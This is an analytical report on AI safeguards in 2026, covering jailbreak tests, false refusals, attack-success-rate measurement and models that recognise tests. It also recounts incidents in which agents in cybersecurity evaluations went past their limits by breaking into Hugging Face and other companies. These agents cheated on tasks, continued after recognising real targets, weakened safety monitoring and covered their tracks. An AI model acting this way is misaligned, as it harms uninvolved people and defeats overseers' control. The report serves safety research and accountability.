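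*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, December 2025) reports on testing by the UK AI Security Institute. The testers broke every model they tried, and found open-weight models about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. A model's general ability was a very weak predictor of its resistance to attack. Within six months, the time needed to break some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours, which Davies attributes to engineering effort. The developer of an open-weight model can put that effort only into the model itself.

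Scale's 44% figure may also understate the risk from an attacker who has the model's parameters, because that attacker can train the refusals away and no company can close their account after a few suspicious requests. The main exception is hazardous knowledge that the developer removed before release, which the attacker has to restore.

Oathout and colleagues conclude from this that if a closed frontier model refuses to explain how a port scanner works, the developer who asked loses help and an attacker simply uses a more permissive model. (A port scanner is a common tool that finds open connections on a network.) The argument is convincing for a port scanner, which any of these models can explain. It is much weaker for tasks that only the strongest closed models can do, because the attacker then has no equally good alternative.

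### The cost of false refusals

A model that refused every request would block every attack but be useless. Artificial Analysis therefore tests each model with both harmful and harmless requests about the same types of harm. Its score is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests the model refuses and the share of harmless requests it answers, with more weight on the refusals.

The weight can determine which model scores higher. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) gives figures from a separate test that illustrate this. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had experts with doctorate-level knowledge write 542 biology prompts. Some ask for information that a model should withhold from the general public, and others ask about harmless or nearly harmless biology. In early November, Claude Opus 5.5 refused about 99% of the hazardous prompts but answered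 only 57% of the harmless ones. Grok 4.7 refused about 80% and answered about 98%.

| Weight on refusals | Claude Opus 5.5 | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as answers | 78 | 89 |
| Twice as much | 85 | 86 |
| Three times as much | 88.5 | 84.5 |

Grok leads until refusals count for a little more than twice as much as answers. The right weight depends on how much harm a wrong answer could do, so choosing it is not a purely technical decision. A heavy weight is reasonable for the most dangerous biology questions, where one failure could contribute to an epidemic. For everyday programming questions, it would mostly penalize models for being useful.

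Oathout and colleagues also count unnecessary refusals as failures. They write four versions of each topic, in order of increasing risk, and check that the model becomes more cautious with each one. This catches a model that reacts to the word "ransomware" instead of to the user's purpose. They think the balance differs between fields, because most people who ask for help with computer security are developers, students and defenders, whereas most people who ask for dangerous detail in other areas should not have it.

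SecureBio also found that scores can change quickly after a model's release. Opus 5.5 answered 37% of the harmless prompts on 29 October and 57% a week later, while its refusals of hazardous prompts hardly changed. Grok's refusals of hazardous prompts fell from 88.5% to about 80% over about a month. In both cases the number of blocks from the developer's outer systems also changed, so the developers had probably adjusted their classifiers.

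Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on hazardous prompts had earlier risen from 46% to 74%. The model itself made all the refusals in the first test, but an outer system made almost all of them in the second. The refusal rate alone would not have shown this shift from alignment to constraint. The change also means that a score from a model's launch may describe safeguards that its developer has since replaced.

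### What an attack success rate measures

Most of these results are attack success rates, which people use to rank models. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many such rankings are unsound. They liken them to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one. Two rates are comparable only if they estimate the same thing and the test measures it accurately.

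One study reported that a new attack method succeeded on 89% of requests and an older one on 31%. The researchers collected 392 replies per request with the new method, counting a success if the most promising one was harmful, but only one reply per request with the old method. Even if each reply had only a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 would be harmful 98% of the time. The new method may still have been better, but we cannot tell from these two percentages.

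The same problem can reverse a ranking of models. Suppose testers have 100 dangerous tasks. Model A gives some forbidden detail on 4% of attempts, whatever the task. Model B gives none on 90 of the tasks, but gives some on 60% of attempts at the other ten. Most of A's failures are complete, usable answers, while most of B's are fragments.

| What counts as a success for the attacker | Model A | Model B | Safer model |
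|---|---|---|---|
| Any forbidden detail in one attempt | 4% | 6% | A |
| Any forbidden detail in ten attempts | 34% | 10% | B |
| A complete answer in one attempt | 3% | 1% | B |

The three rows describe the same two models, and the best measure depends on the threat model. If a service bans users after one suspicious request, the single-attempt rates are relevant. If an attacker has plenty of time, the ten-attempt rates matter more. A novice who cannot fill gaps in a partial answer is a threat only if the model gives complete answers. None of the rows weights tasks by how dangerous they are. If B's ten weak tasks were the most dangerous, a buyer might sensibly choose A.

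In Anthropic's tests, the number of successful attacks also depended on the definition of success. Attacks exposed 13 high-risk weaknesses in the original classifiers, but only four of those attacks got answers to all eight questions.

Some tests include harmless requests, so a model that answers them helpfully will look unsafe. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at an earlier set of 160 supposedly forbidden prompts, one of which asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline.

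The judge that scores the replies adds errors of its own. If α is the true success rate, the test will on average report

(share of real successes that the judge catches) × α + (share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts) × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and a judge classifies about 80% of each system's replies correctly. The test reports an attack success rate of 46% for one system and 60% for the other. This can happen if the judge catches 76% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 16% of failed ones as successes for the first system, but catches 90% and wrongly counts 30% for the second. They recommend that testers measure the judge's error rates separately for each model, which few studies do.

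Judge error matters even more for the best current models, because their rates are so low. Suppose the true rate is 1%, and the judge catches 95% of successes but wrongly counts 1% of failures as successes. The measured rate will be about 1.9%, and about half of the counted successes will be mistakes. Uneven judging could therefore explain the 0.9-point difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on chemical misuse, but not the difference between 44% and less than 1% in Scale's test. These comparisons are fairly reliable for separating strong safeguards from weak ones, but much less reliable for ranking the best models.

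There is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or how they compare across models, according to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report published by the research organisation GovAI. A shared method for evaluating safeguards would help.

### Models that recognise tests

All these tests assume that a model behaves the same way under test as in use. The International AI Safety Report 2026 found that pre-release evaluations do not always predict real-world behaviour, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. One possible reason is that the model can detect when it is being tested.

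In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked them which came from tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, where 0.5 is chance, and people scored 0.92. Both did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats. These models are now old, and more capable ones may well do better.

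Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic found some evidence that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, behaved well in tests partly because it recognised them. The model sometimes wrote that it was probably being tested. When researchers suppressed internal activity associated with that recognition, it misbehaved somewhat more often.

If a model can recognise tests, the measured rate of harmful help could be well below the rate in use. Suppose a model helps with 10% of dangerous requests that it takes to be real, but with only 2% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises three quarters of the test requests, the testers will measure a rate of 4%, while the rate in use is 10%.

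If a separate classifier then blocks 90% of the harmful replies, the measured rate falls from 4% to 0.4% and the true rate from 10% to 1%. Testers who compare results with the classifier on and off still underestimate how often the product fails, but they correctly measure how much the classifier helps. The classifier processes a message the same way whether a tester or a criminal sent it, although criminals may send messages that the testers did not think of.

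Probes may lack some of this advantage because they read the internal activity of the model they guard. If that activity differs between tests and real use, a probe that works well in the laboratory might miss more once deployed. Anthropic ran its probe on a month of real traffic but measured only how often the system refused requests. The evidence that it stops attacks came from red-teamers.

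## Incident reports, investigations and lawsuits of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents in several cybersecurity tests acted against real companies and people. Testers in a controlled test know which safeguards are on and which attacks they have tried, but the operators of these agents had to work out afterwards what had happened. The incidents are some of the best public evidence of how limits on AI agents fail when the failure is unplanned.

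### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit flaws in software. The agents got around limits on their internet access and contacted one another, both of which OpenAI had tried to prevent. They also looked for answers to their tasks on other companies' computers, including Hugging Face's. An internal model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this.

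OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. OpenAI found that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Agents that could not finish a task rarely gave up, and some turned to riskier and less acceptable methods. Many had already got the right answer by cheating but wrongly expected the scoring software to reject it. The attack on Hugging Face therefore did not improve their scores.

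Few safeguards were running during these tests. OpenAI had left out the classifiers, the Auto-Review feature and the standing instructions that it uses in its products. The monitors that read a model's written reasoning did not cover the tests. The remaining safeguards were the sandbox and the general security monitoring of OpenAI's computers. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but it depended on a service with flaws that the company did not know about.

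In late May, about six weeks before the attack, a team at OpenAI noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not realise how significant this was. Their staff fixed the faults they knew about, rebuilt the affected service and let the tests resume. Agents reached the internet again on 8 July, the day the rebuild finished.

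Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, the day agents gained administrator access to one of the company's own research clusters. OpenAI linked this activity to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July. By OpenAI's dates, 54 days passed between the first unauthorised internet access and the alarm that led to the investigation.

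*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July. The agents had reached five customer datasets, a database, internal credentials and some of the company's source code repositories. Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in any software it shipped, but Dubach warns that the agents may still have had the access to make one.

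The agents also broke into an application run by a customer of another company, Modal, and copied some private test data to a public page. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected. It isolated the model that had done most of the damage, delayed its main training runs and began the changes to its sandboxes and monitoring it described in August.

OpenAI also estimated what its usual safeguards would have done. In later tests, models could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's surrounding software and instructions. The company's current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI had improved the monitor during the investigation to better detect the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident, and it may miss a different kind of incident.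 The hundredfold reduction also combines the effects of the software and the instructions, and instructions work only on a model that is disposed to follow them.

### Anthropic's models and three companies

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems. These six runs affected three organisations, and four of the runs affected the same one.

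In each test, the model had to find a secret on a simulated network. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. But the testing firm Irregular had supplied an environment that was connected to the internet, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Claude therefore did not have to defeat any barrier to get out.

The models had been through their normal safety training, but Anthropic was not using the classifiers and monitoring that protect its public products. The earliest incidents took place in April, and nobody found them until Anthropic began its review on 23 July. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and told the affected organisations on 27 July. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

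In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a company and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another case, a harmful program that Claude Mythos 5 had put online ran on 15 outside systems in about an hour. One of these systems belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems. An internal research model broke into an application belonging to the remaining organisation.

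The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually wrote that the system was real but continued anyway. Mythos 5 wrote early on that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The internal model, the newest of the three, stopped when it found evidence that its target was unrelated to the exercise.

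Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had given the models false information about where they were. That reasonably describes how each run began, but it is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that the system was real. A person taking part in the same exercise would be expected to stop and ask. Anthropic itself says Mythos 5's behaviour fell short of what it wants, regardless of where the model believed it was.

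The company also sees signs that newer models behave better, but cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. But in September, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported simulations in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks through other people's software more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Developers therefore can't assume that the problem will disappear as models improve.

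### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

AISI had an incident of its own between 25 and 28 July, which it disclosed in August. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it was testing seven models on simulated networks. In ten of the 122 runs, agents went beyond their task and took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, across nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

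AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. It had also switched off the developers' cybersecurity classifiers, which it can do as a trusted tester. The agents ran in a sandbox that separated them from the institute's other systems. None of them tried to break out, but they had no need to, since they already had internet access.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainers. One maintainer, a volunteer with no connection to the test, became suspicious and refused, in effect acting as one of the test's safeguards. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that this depended on people's vigilance.

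General security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine on the morning of 28 July. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and had stopped all the runs within an hour. By then, the unauthorised activity had been going on for up to three days. AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the test itself. Such monitoring might have blocked the agent much earlier.

As at OpenAI, difficult tasks seem to have contributed. A mistake in the instructions for some runs led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed without going beyond the task. But it also went beyond the task in some runs where it had everything it needed. The instructions did not forbid the agent from contacting real people, because AISI had not previously thought that a model with alignment training would need to be told not to.

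AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing. By then it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run, and reconsidered how it designs them. The pause was sensible, but it had a downside for everyone else, because for about two months one of the few public bodies able to test the most capable models was not running its most demanding cybersecurity tests.

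### Which safeguards were switched off

In all three cases, the testers had deliberately left off safeguards that protect the public products. The controls on internet access differed.

| Tester | Developers' classifiers | Monitoring during the tests | Internet access |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Off | General security alerts only | Blocked, but agents got around the controls |
| Anthropic | Off | Usual monitoring off | Open by mistake |
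| AISI | Off | General security alerts only | Open on purpose |

Testers switch classifiers off to learn what a model could do for a criminal who had got past them, since a test with the classifiers on might measure only the classifiers. AISI calls testing with them off common practice, but Anthropic acknowledges that it is safe only if the test is properly contained. Without other layers of defence, a single wrong network setting can expose strangers to the model.

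These incidents are therefore mainly evidence about containment and oversight during research, and provide little evidence about how often the safeguards on a released product fail. Their value as evidence about containment also varies, because only OpenAI's agents overcame a barrier that engineers had built to hold them. Anthropic's barrier was missing, and AISI had decided not to have one.

In response to AISI's findings, Anthropic said the tests were not representative of its production models and that there was "no evidence here of an escape from a secure environment", while OpenAI said the conditions "do not reflect ordinary use", according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*. Anthropic has also said its public safeguards would have blocked what Claude did to the three companies. That may well be true, but Anthropic did not publish a test alongside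 the claim, whereas OpenAI did run its review system on records from its own incident.

Safeguards on public products offer some reassurance to customers but much less to anyone else with a computer on the internet, because developers run their newest models internally before those safeguards are in place. Alan Chan of GovAI told reporters in September that models inside the companies had not necessarily been through much safety testing. He thought that running them with "cyber safeguards off" was potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Hugging Face was not taking part in OpenAI's test, and ChatGPT's classifiers could not protect it from a model that ran without them.

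### Later cases and the Binance theft

Further incidents followed the July disclosures. OpenAI reported one that occurred on 29 July, during a test of its models at Irregular, according to CyberScoop. Two days earlier, Anthropic had notified Irregular of the three incidents in its own tests. OpenAI said it would review how outside firms test its models, including their requests for internet access and the conditions for stopping a test.

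In October, agents in an alignment test involving the contractor Trajectory Labs probed the website of Epoch AI, a research group, and impersonated its staff. Epoch AI counted three such events in *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* and said that the agents accessed no private data. The same month, ABC News reported that OpenAI had described two cases in which its agents weakened the company's safety monitoring.

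Hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record. Futurism reported that Binance's investigation found the hackers had spent months preparing, which included hijacking an AI tool. Binance was using this tool for its own work, so whatever safeguards it had chosen were presumably on.

At Binance, people wanted to misuse the tool, whereas the agents in the summer's tests had overstepped without being asked to. The relevant safeguards were limits on who could instruct the tool and what it could do for them, like the email agent's permissions. Containing a model during research would not have helped.

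The size of the theft does not measure how badly those safeguards failed. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the hijacked tool was the only new element and that the attackers needed no AI for the other steps. They might have found another way in if they had failed to hijack the tool. But giving an AI tool access to valuable systems gives attackers one more target, and Binance's case shows that they will try to hijack it.

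### OpenAI's training pauses

In the summer, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August, when OpenAI published its full account of the Hugging Face incident. It was running smaller training runs to check the models' behaviour and the new safeguards before going ahead.

OpenAI paused training from 20 September to 1 October after disclosing another escape from a test environment. Gioino notes that this was its second pause in three months. The August changes had therefore not contained every agent, but the escape does not show that the finished design is inadequate, because OpenAI was still moving some work to the new environments when it announced the changes.

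Oversight appears to have become faster. Even in the September case where staff missed OpenAI's targets, they stopped the run within hours of the alarm, whereas weeks had passed in the summer. The pauses are fairly good evidence that the company takes the problem seriously, since delays are expensive. They are weaker evidence that it had solved the problem before resuming, because OpenAI decided for itself when to resume.

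### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a lawsuit against OpenAI. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) relies on state unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The unfair competition claim fits the allegation that OpenAI misled customers and the public about its safeguards. Public nuisance covers harm to the community, and the state argues that OpenAI's tests endanger anyone whose computer is connected to the internet.

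The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards, broke its own internal policies and put growth ahead of safety. It calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". It also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI has admitted some of the underlying facts, but not the state's interpretation of them.

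| Issue | What OpenAI has said publicly | What California alleges |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards in the tests | It intentionally did not enable them | OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them without proper oversight |
| Early warnings | Some signs should have led to an earlier response | OpenAI ignored or missed signs for weeks |
| Sandbox | It had tested the sandbox, and agents exploited unknown flaws | The environment was flawed and exploitable |
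| Discovery | Its own alert on 19 July led to the investigation | OpenAI claims it learned of the loss of control from Hugging Face |

The disagreement about discovery bears on how well OpenAI's monitoring worked. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* reported OpenAI's first account, in which its security team discovered the unusual activity, Hugging Face's team separately detected and stopped it on its side, and the two then made contact. If the state is right, OpenAI's monitoring had not revealed the problem before a victim reported it. Either way, OpenAI made the connection only after Hugging Face had gone public.

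The state says in its complaint that OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had published only 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, according to Fortune. The two counts may use different definitions, and many of the 80 incidents may have been minor, so the gap does not prove that OpenAI hid 60 serious incidents. Outsiders cannot check this without a list, and the state complains that OpenAI has refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about.

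*California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) notes that CyberScoop asked OpenAI for comment but includes no reply. OpenAI's August account contains the start of a defence, which is that the company had tested its sandbox and agents defeated it through flaws nobody there knew about. OpenAI could also point out that AISI, a public body, switched off classifiers too and describes the practice as common.

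That defence is stronger for May than for July. Before any agent had reached the internet, OpenAI could reasonably have trusted a sandbox that had passed its tests. After a team saw agents online in late May, the company had evidence that the sandbox did not work, but it kept testing models' ability to break into computers. OpenAI attributes this to poor communication between its teams, which may explain why it happened but is a weak answer to a claim of inadequate oversight.

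### The European Commission's inquiry

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce those models' risks. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, inspect models and restrict their sale in the EU, as The Next Web reported that month.

In October the Commission's AI Office sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the office judged the documents insufficient, according to Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the office's first requests to leading developers concerned security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether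 models run in environments they cannot break out of.

By early December the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The investigations could open that month or slip to January. Bloomberg cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. The Commission's official position was that it had only asked for information and was assessing the replies. It has not accused either company of breaking the law.

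The AI Act's exemption for research creates a legal difficulty. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. Some lawyers think it does not, because both companies' incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could instead count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research, in which case the Commission would be enforcing the developer's duty to manage risk.

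The lawyers' argument looks strongest for the model that OpenAI never intended to release, which was behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and weaker for Mythos 5, which Anthropic also offers to customers. Exempting research makes sense while experiments affect only the researchers' own computers, but Hugging Face and the three companies in Anthropic's tests had not agreed to take part. If a broad exemption covered those cases too, the Act's rules on risk would not apply at the stage when developers most often switch off their safeguards. The courts would probably have to decide whether the text of the law allows the Commission to avoid that result.

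### What incident reports leave out

A single well-documented incident can prove that a failure is possible. After the Hugging Face attack, nobody can reasonably claim that a sandbox is safe because it has passed its developer's tests. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler said the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic established that the risk was no longer hypothetical, though they did not establish an industry pattern. Incident reports also reveal how people responded, which is hard to learn from a planned test. No test of OpenAI's monitors would have shown that one team could see agents on the internet while the people in charge of the response did not understand what that meant.

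Incident reports cannot show how often safeguards hold. Anthropic found unauthorised access in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI found unauthorised actions in ten of 122 runs, or about one in 12. The tests differed too much to compare these rates, although Mythos 5 was involved in both cases and AISI's rate is almost 2,000 times as high. AISI counted attempts as well as successes, gave its agents open internet access and set them one very hard challenge, while Anthropic's total covered many different tests. AISI's runs were also not independent, since later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Neither rate measures the safeguards used on public products, because these were off during the tests.

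Some incidents may also have gone unnoticed. Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI's disclosure and found break-ins that at least two of the victims had not noticed. Its search may have missed others. Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review agents' records "super, super unreliable". His colleague Sam Manning said the agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to cover their tracks.

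Companies then choose what to publish and when. Three days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, neither company had given the exact date of the attack. OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August, alongside a separate report by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) identifies matters that OpenAI had still not disclosed. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age. Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the organisations that Claude had attacked, which is a good reason but still leaves outside researchers with less to examine.

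Incidents missing from the public record make safeguards look better than they are. But published incidents leave out the attempts that safeguards stopped, which makes the safeguards look worse, and outsiders cannot tell which effect is larger. To calculate a failure rate, researchers would need to know how many runs took place, which safeguards were on in each, and how many attempts those safeguards blocked. If California obtains the full list of incidents from OpenAI, it will have a much better count of the failures but still won't know how many attempts were blocked.

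## Outside reviews and the dispute over relying on constraints

Outside reviewers can sometimes read what companies leave out of their public reports. The evaluation organisation METR did this for Anthropic in October 2026. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training.

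### Anthropic's argument and METR's verdict

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes its case in eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Several others are about the models' dispositions. Anthropic thinks it "very unlikely" that a model has severe, undiscovered misalignment that affects all its behaviour. The company is less sure of its safeguards, and thinks it only "somewhat likely" that they would prevent a catastrophe if a model did have such misalignment.

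Those safeguards include sandboxes, classifiers that can block actions, code reviews, and monitoring that examines a model's activity afterwards. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" in its previous report to "low" in this one.

In a METR review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section of Anthropic's Risk Report, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called the company's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one.

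Jurkovic and his co-authors relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples that the company withheld from the public. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a careful reader of the public version would probably have trusted the monitoring too much.

METR's reasoning offers little reassurance about stronger models. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model that is able to cause one, is inclined to, and gets past its constraints. With invented chances of 1%, 5% and 20%, the overall chance is 0.01%. If the next model has a 50% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe and the other two chances stay the same, the overall chance rises to 0.5%, fifty times as high, even though the company's alignment training and constraints are no worse. The increase would probably be even larger, because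 a more capable model should also be better at getting past its constraints.

METR had reached similar verdicts before. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the same was true of Claude Opus 4.6, but found several of the supporting claims weak.

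### What reviewers can see and publish

A reviewer's verdict is worth more if the reviewer saw the important evidence and could publish it. METR's terms with Anthropic varied a good deal within a few months. Before the release of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) made an unpaid, preliminary assessment of how well the model could do AI research. In November it published a much deeper study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

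| METR's work | What METR saw | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 (September) | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days of testing | Could review and edit the summary |
| Misalignment risk (October) | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact the review, but redacted nothing |
| Speed of AI research (November) | The private risk report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

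METR saw far more material in November than in October, but the public could check less of its reasoning. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. That concern is legitimate, because a review that helped competitors build dangerous models faster would defeat its own purpose. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted evidence, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

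Outside reviews can be published with less redaction than this. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text.

Anthropic has since offered more access. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside the company. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff were getting company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis. Jurkovic and his co-authors had started work before the announcement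 and did not have this access.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify an auditor who had lived with or dated the people being audited.

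METR's published criticism of Anthropic counts against the idea that it simply protects the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. But METR also agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, as it had in at least three earlier reviews of Anthropic. This record is consistent with either an honest reviewer of a careful company or a friendly reviewer who criticises the methods but always accepts the conclusion.

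Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outside scientists should be able to read an evaluator's report and form their own view of the risk. Cotra worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, so the standard would apply to her own work. Publishing the evidence would also make it harder for companies to get away with choosing lenient evaluators.

Preparing for an outside review can itself uncover incidents. In August, Anthropic's staff were gathering transcripts for METR when they found a set that their first search for break-ins had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that these transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

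### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. On 1 October, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The company did not say what the information was.

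The researchers were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak said OpenAI told him it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job and he got no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving people's ability to monitor AI models. According to the three researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

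OpenAI rejected this account. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company described a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information.

Both sides could be partly right. Someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share a document that company rules protect, and a company can enforce a rule more strictly against people whose work it finds inconvenient. Outsiders cannot judge without knowing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share.

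The researchers said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. This could happen even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals. An employee who is unsure what the rules allow has a strong reason to tell an evaluator as little as possible. Even an evaluator with access to every internal system may need that employee to explain which records matter. The letter also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company. Staff would need written rules about what they may tell those monitors.

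Outside criticism continued. Three weeks after the first reports, METR announced that a pilot test of OpenAI's internal monitoring had uncovered several new vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

### The case for putting constraints first

METR's doubts about both safeguards and alignment training raise the question of which to improve first. In *Should we control AI instead of aligning it?* (2025), the alignment researcher Jan Leike gives two reasons for using constraints. They let people use models that are not sufficiently aligned, and they add a safeguard if models are less aligned than their developers think. He is especially interested in the first reason because people may want capable models to help with alignment research as soon as possible.

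Supporters of constraints go further than Leike does, arguing that no test of a model's dispositions is as direct as a test of a constraint. An engineer can order a model to attack a sandbox in the same environment where the company plans to use it, and see whether it gets out. A blocked network connection also works whether a model that says it has good intentions is honest, mistaken or lying.

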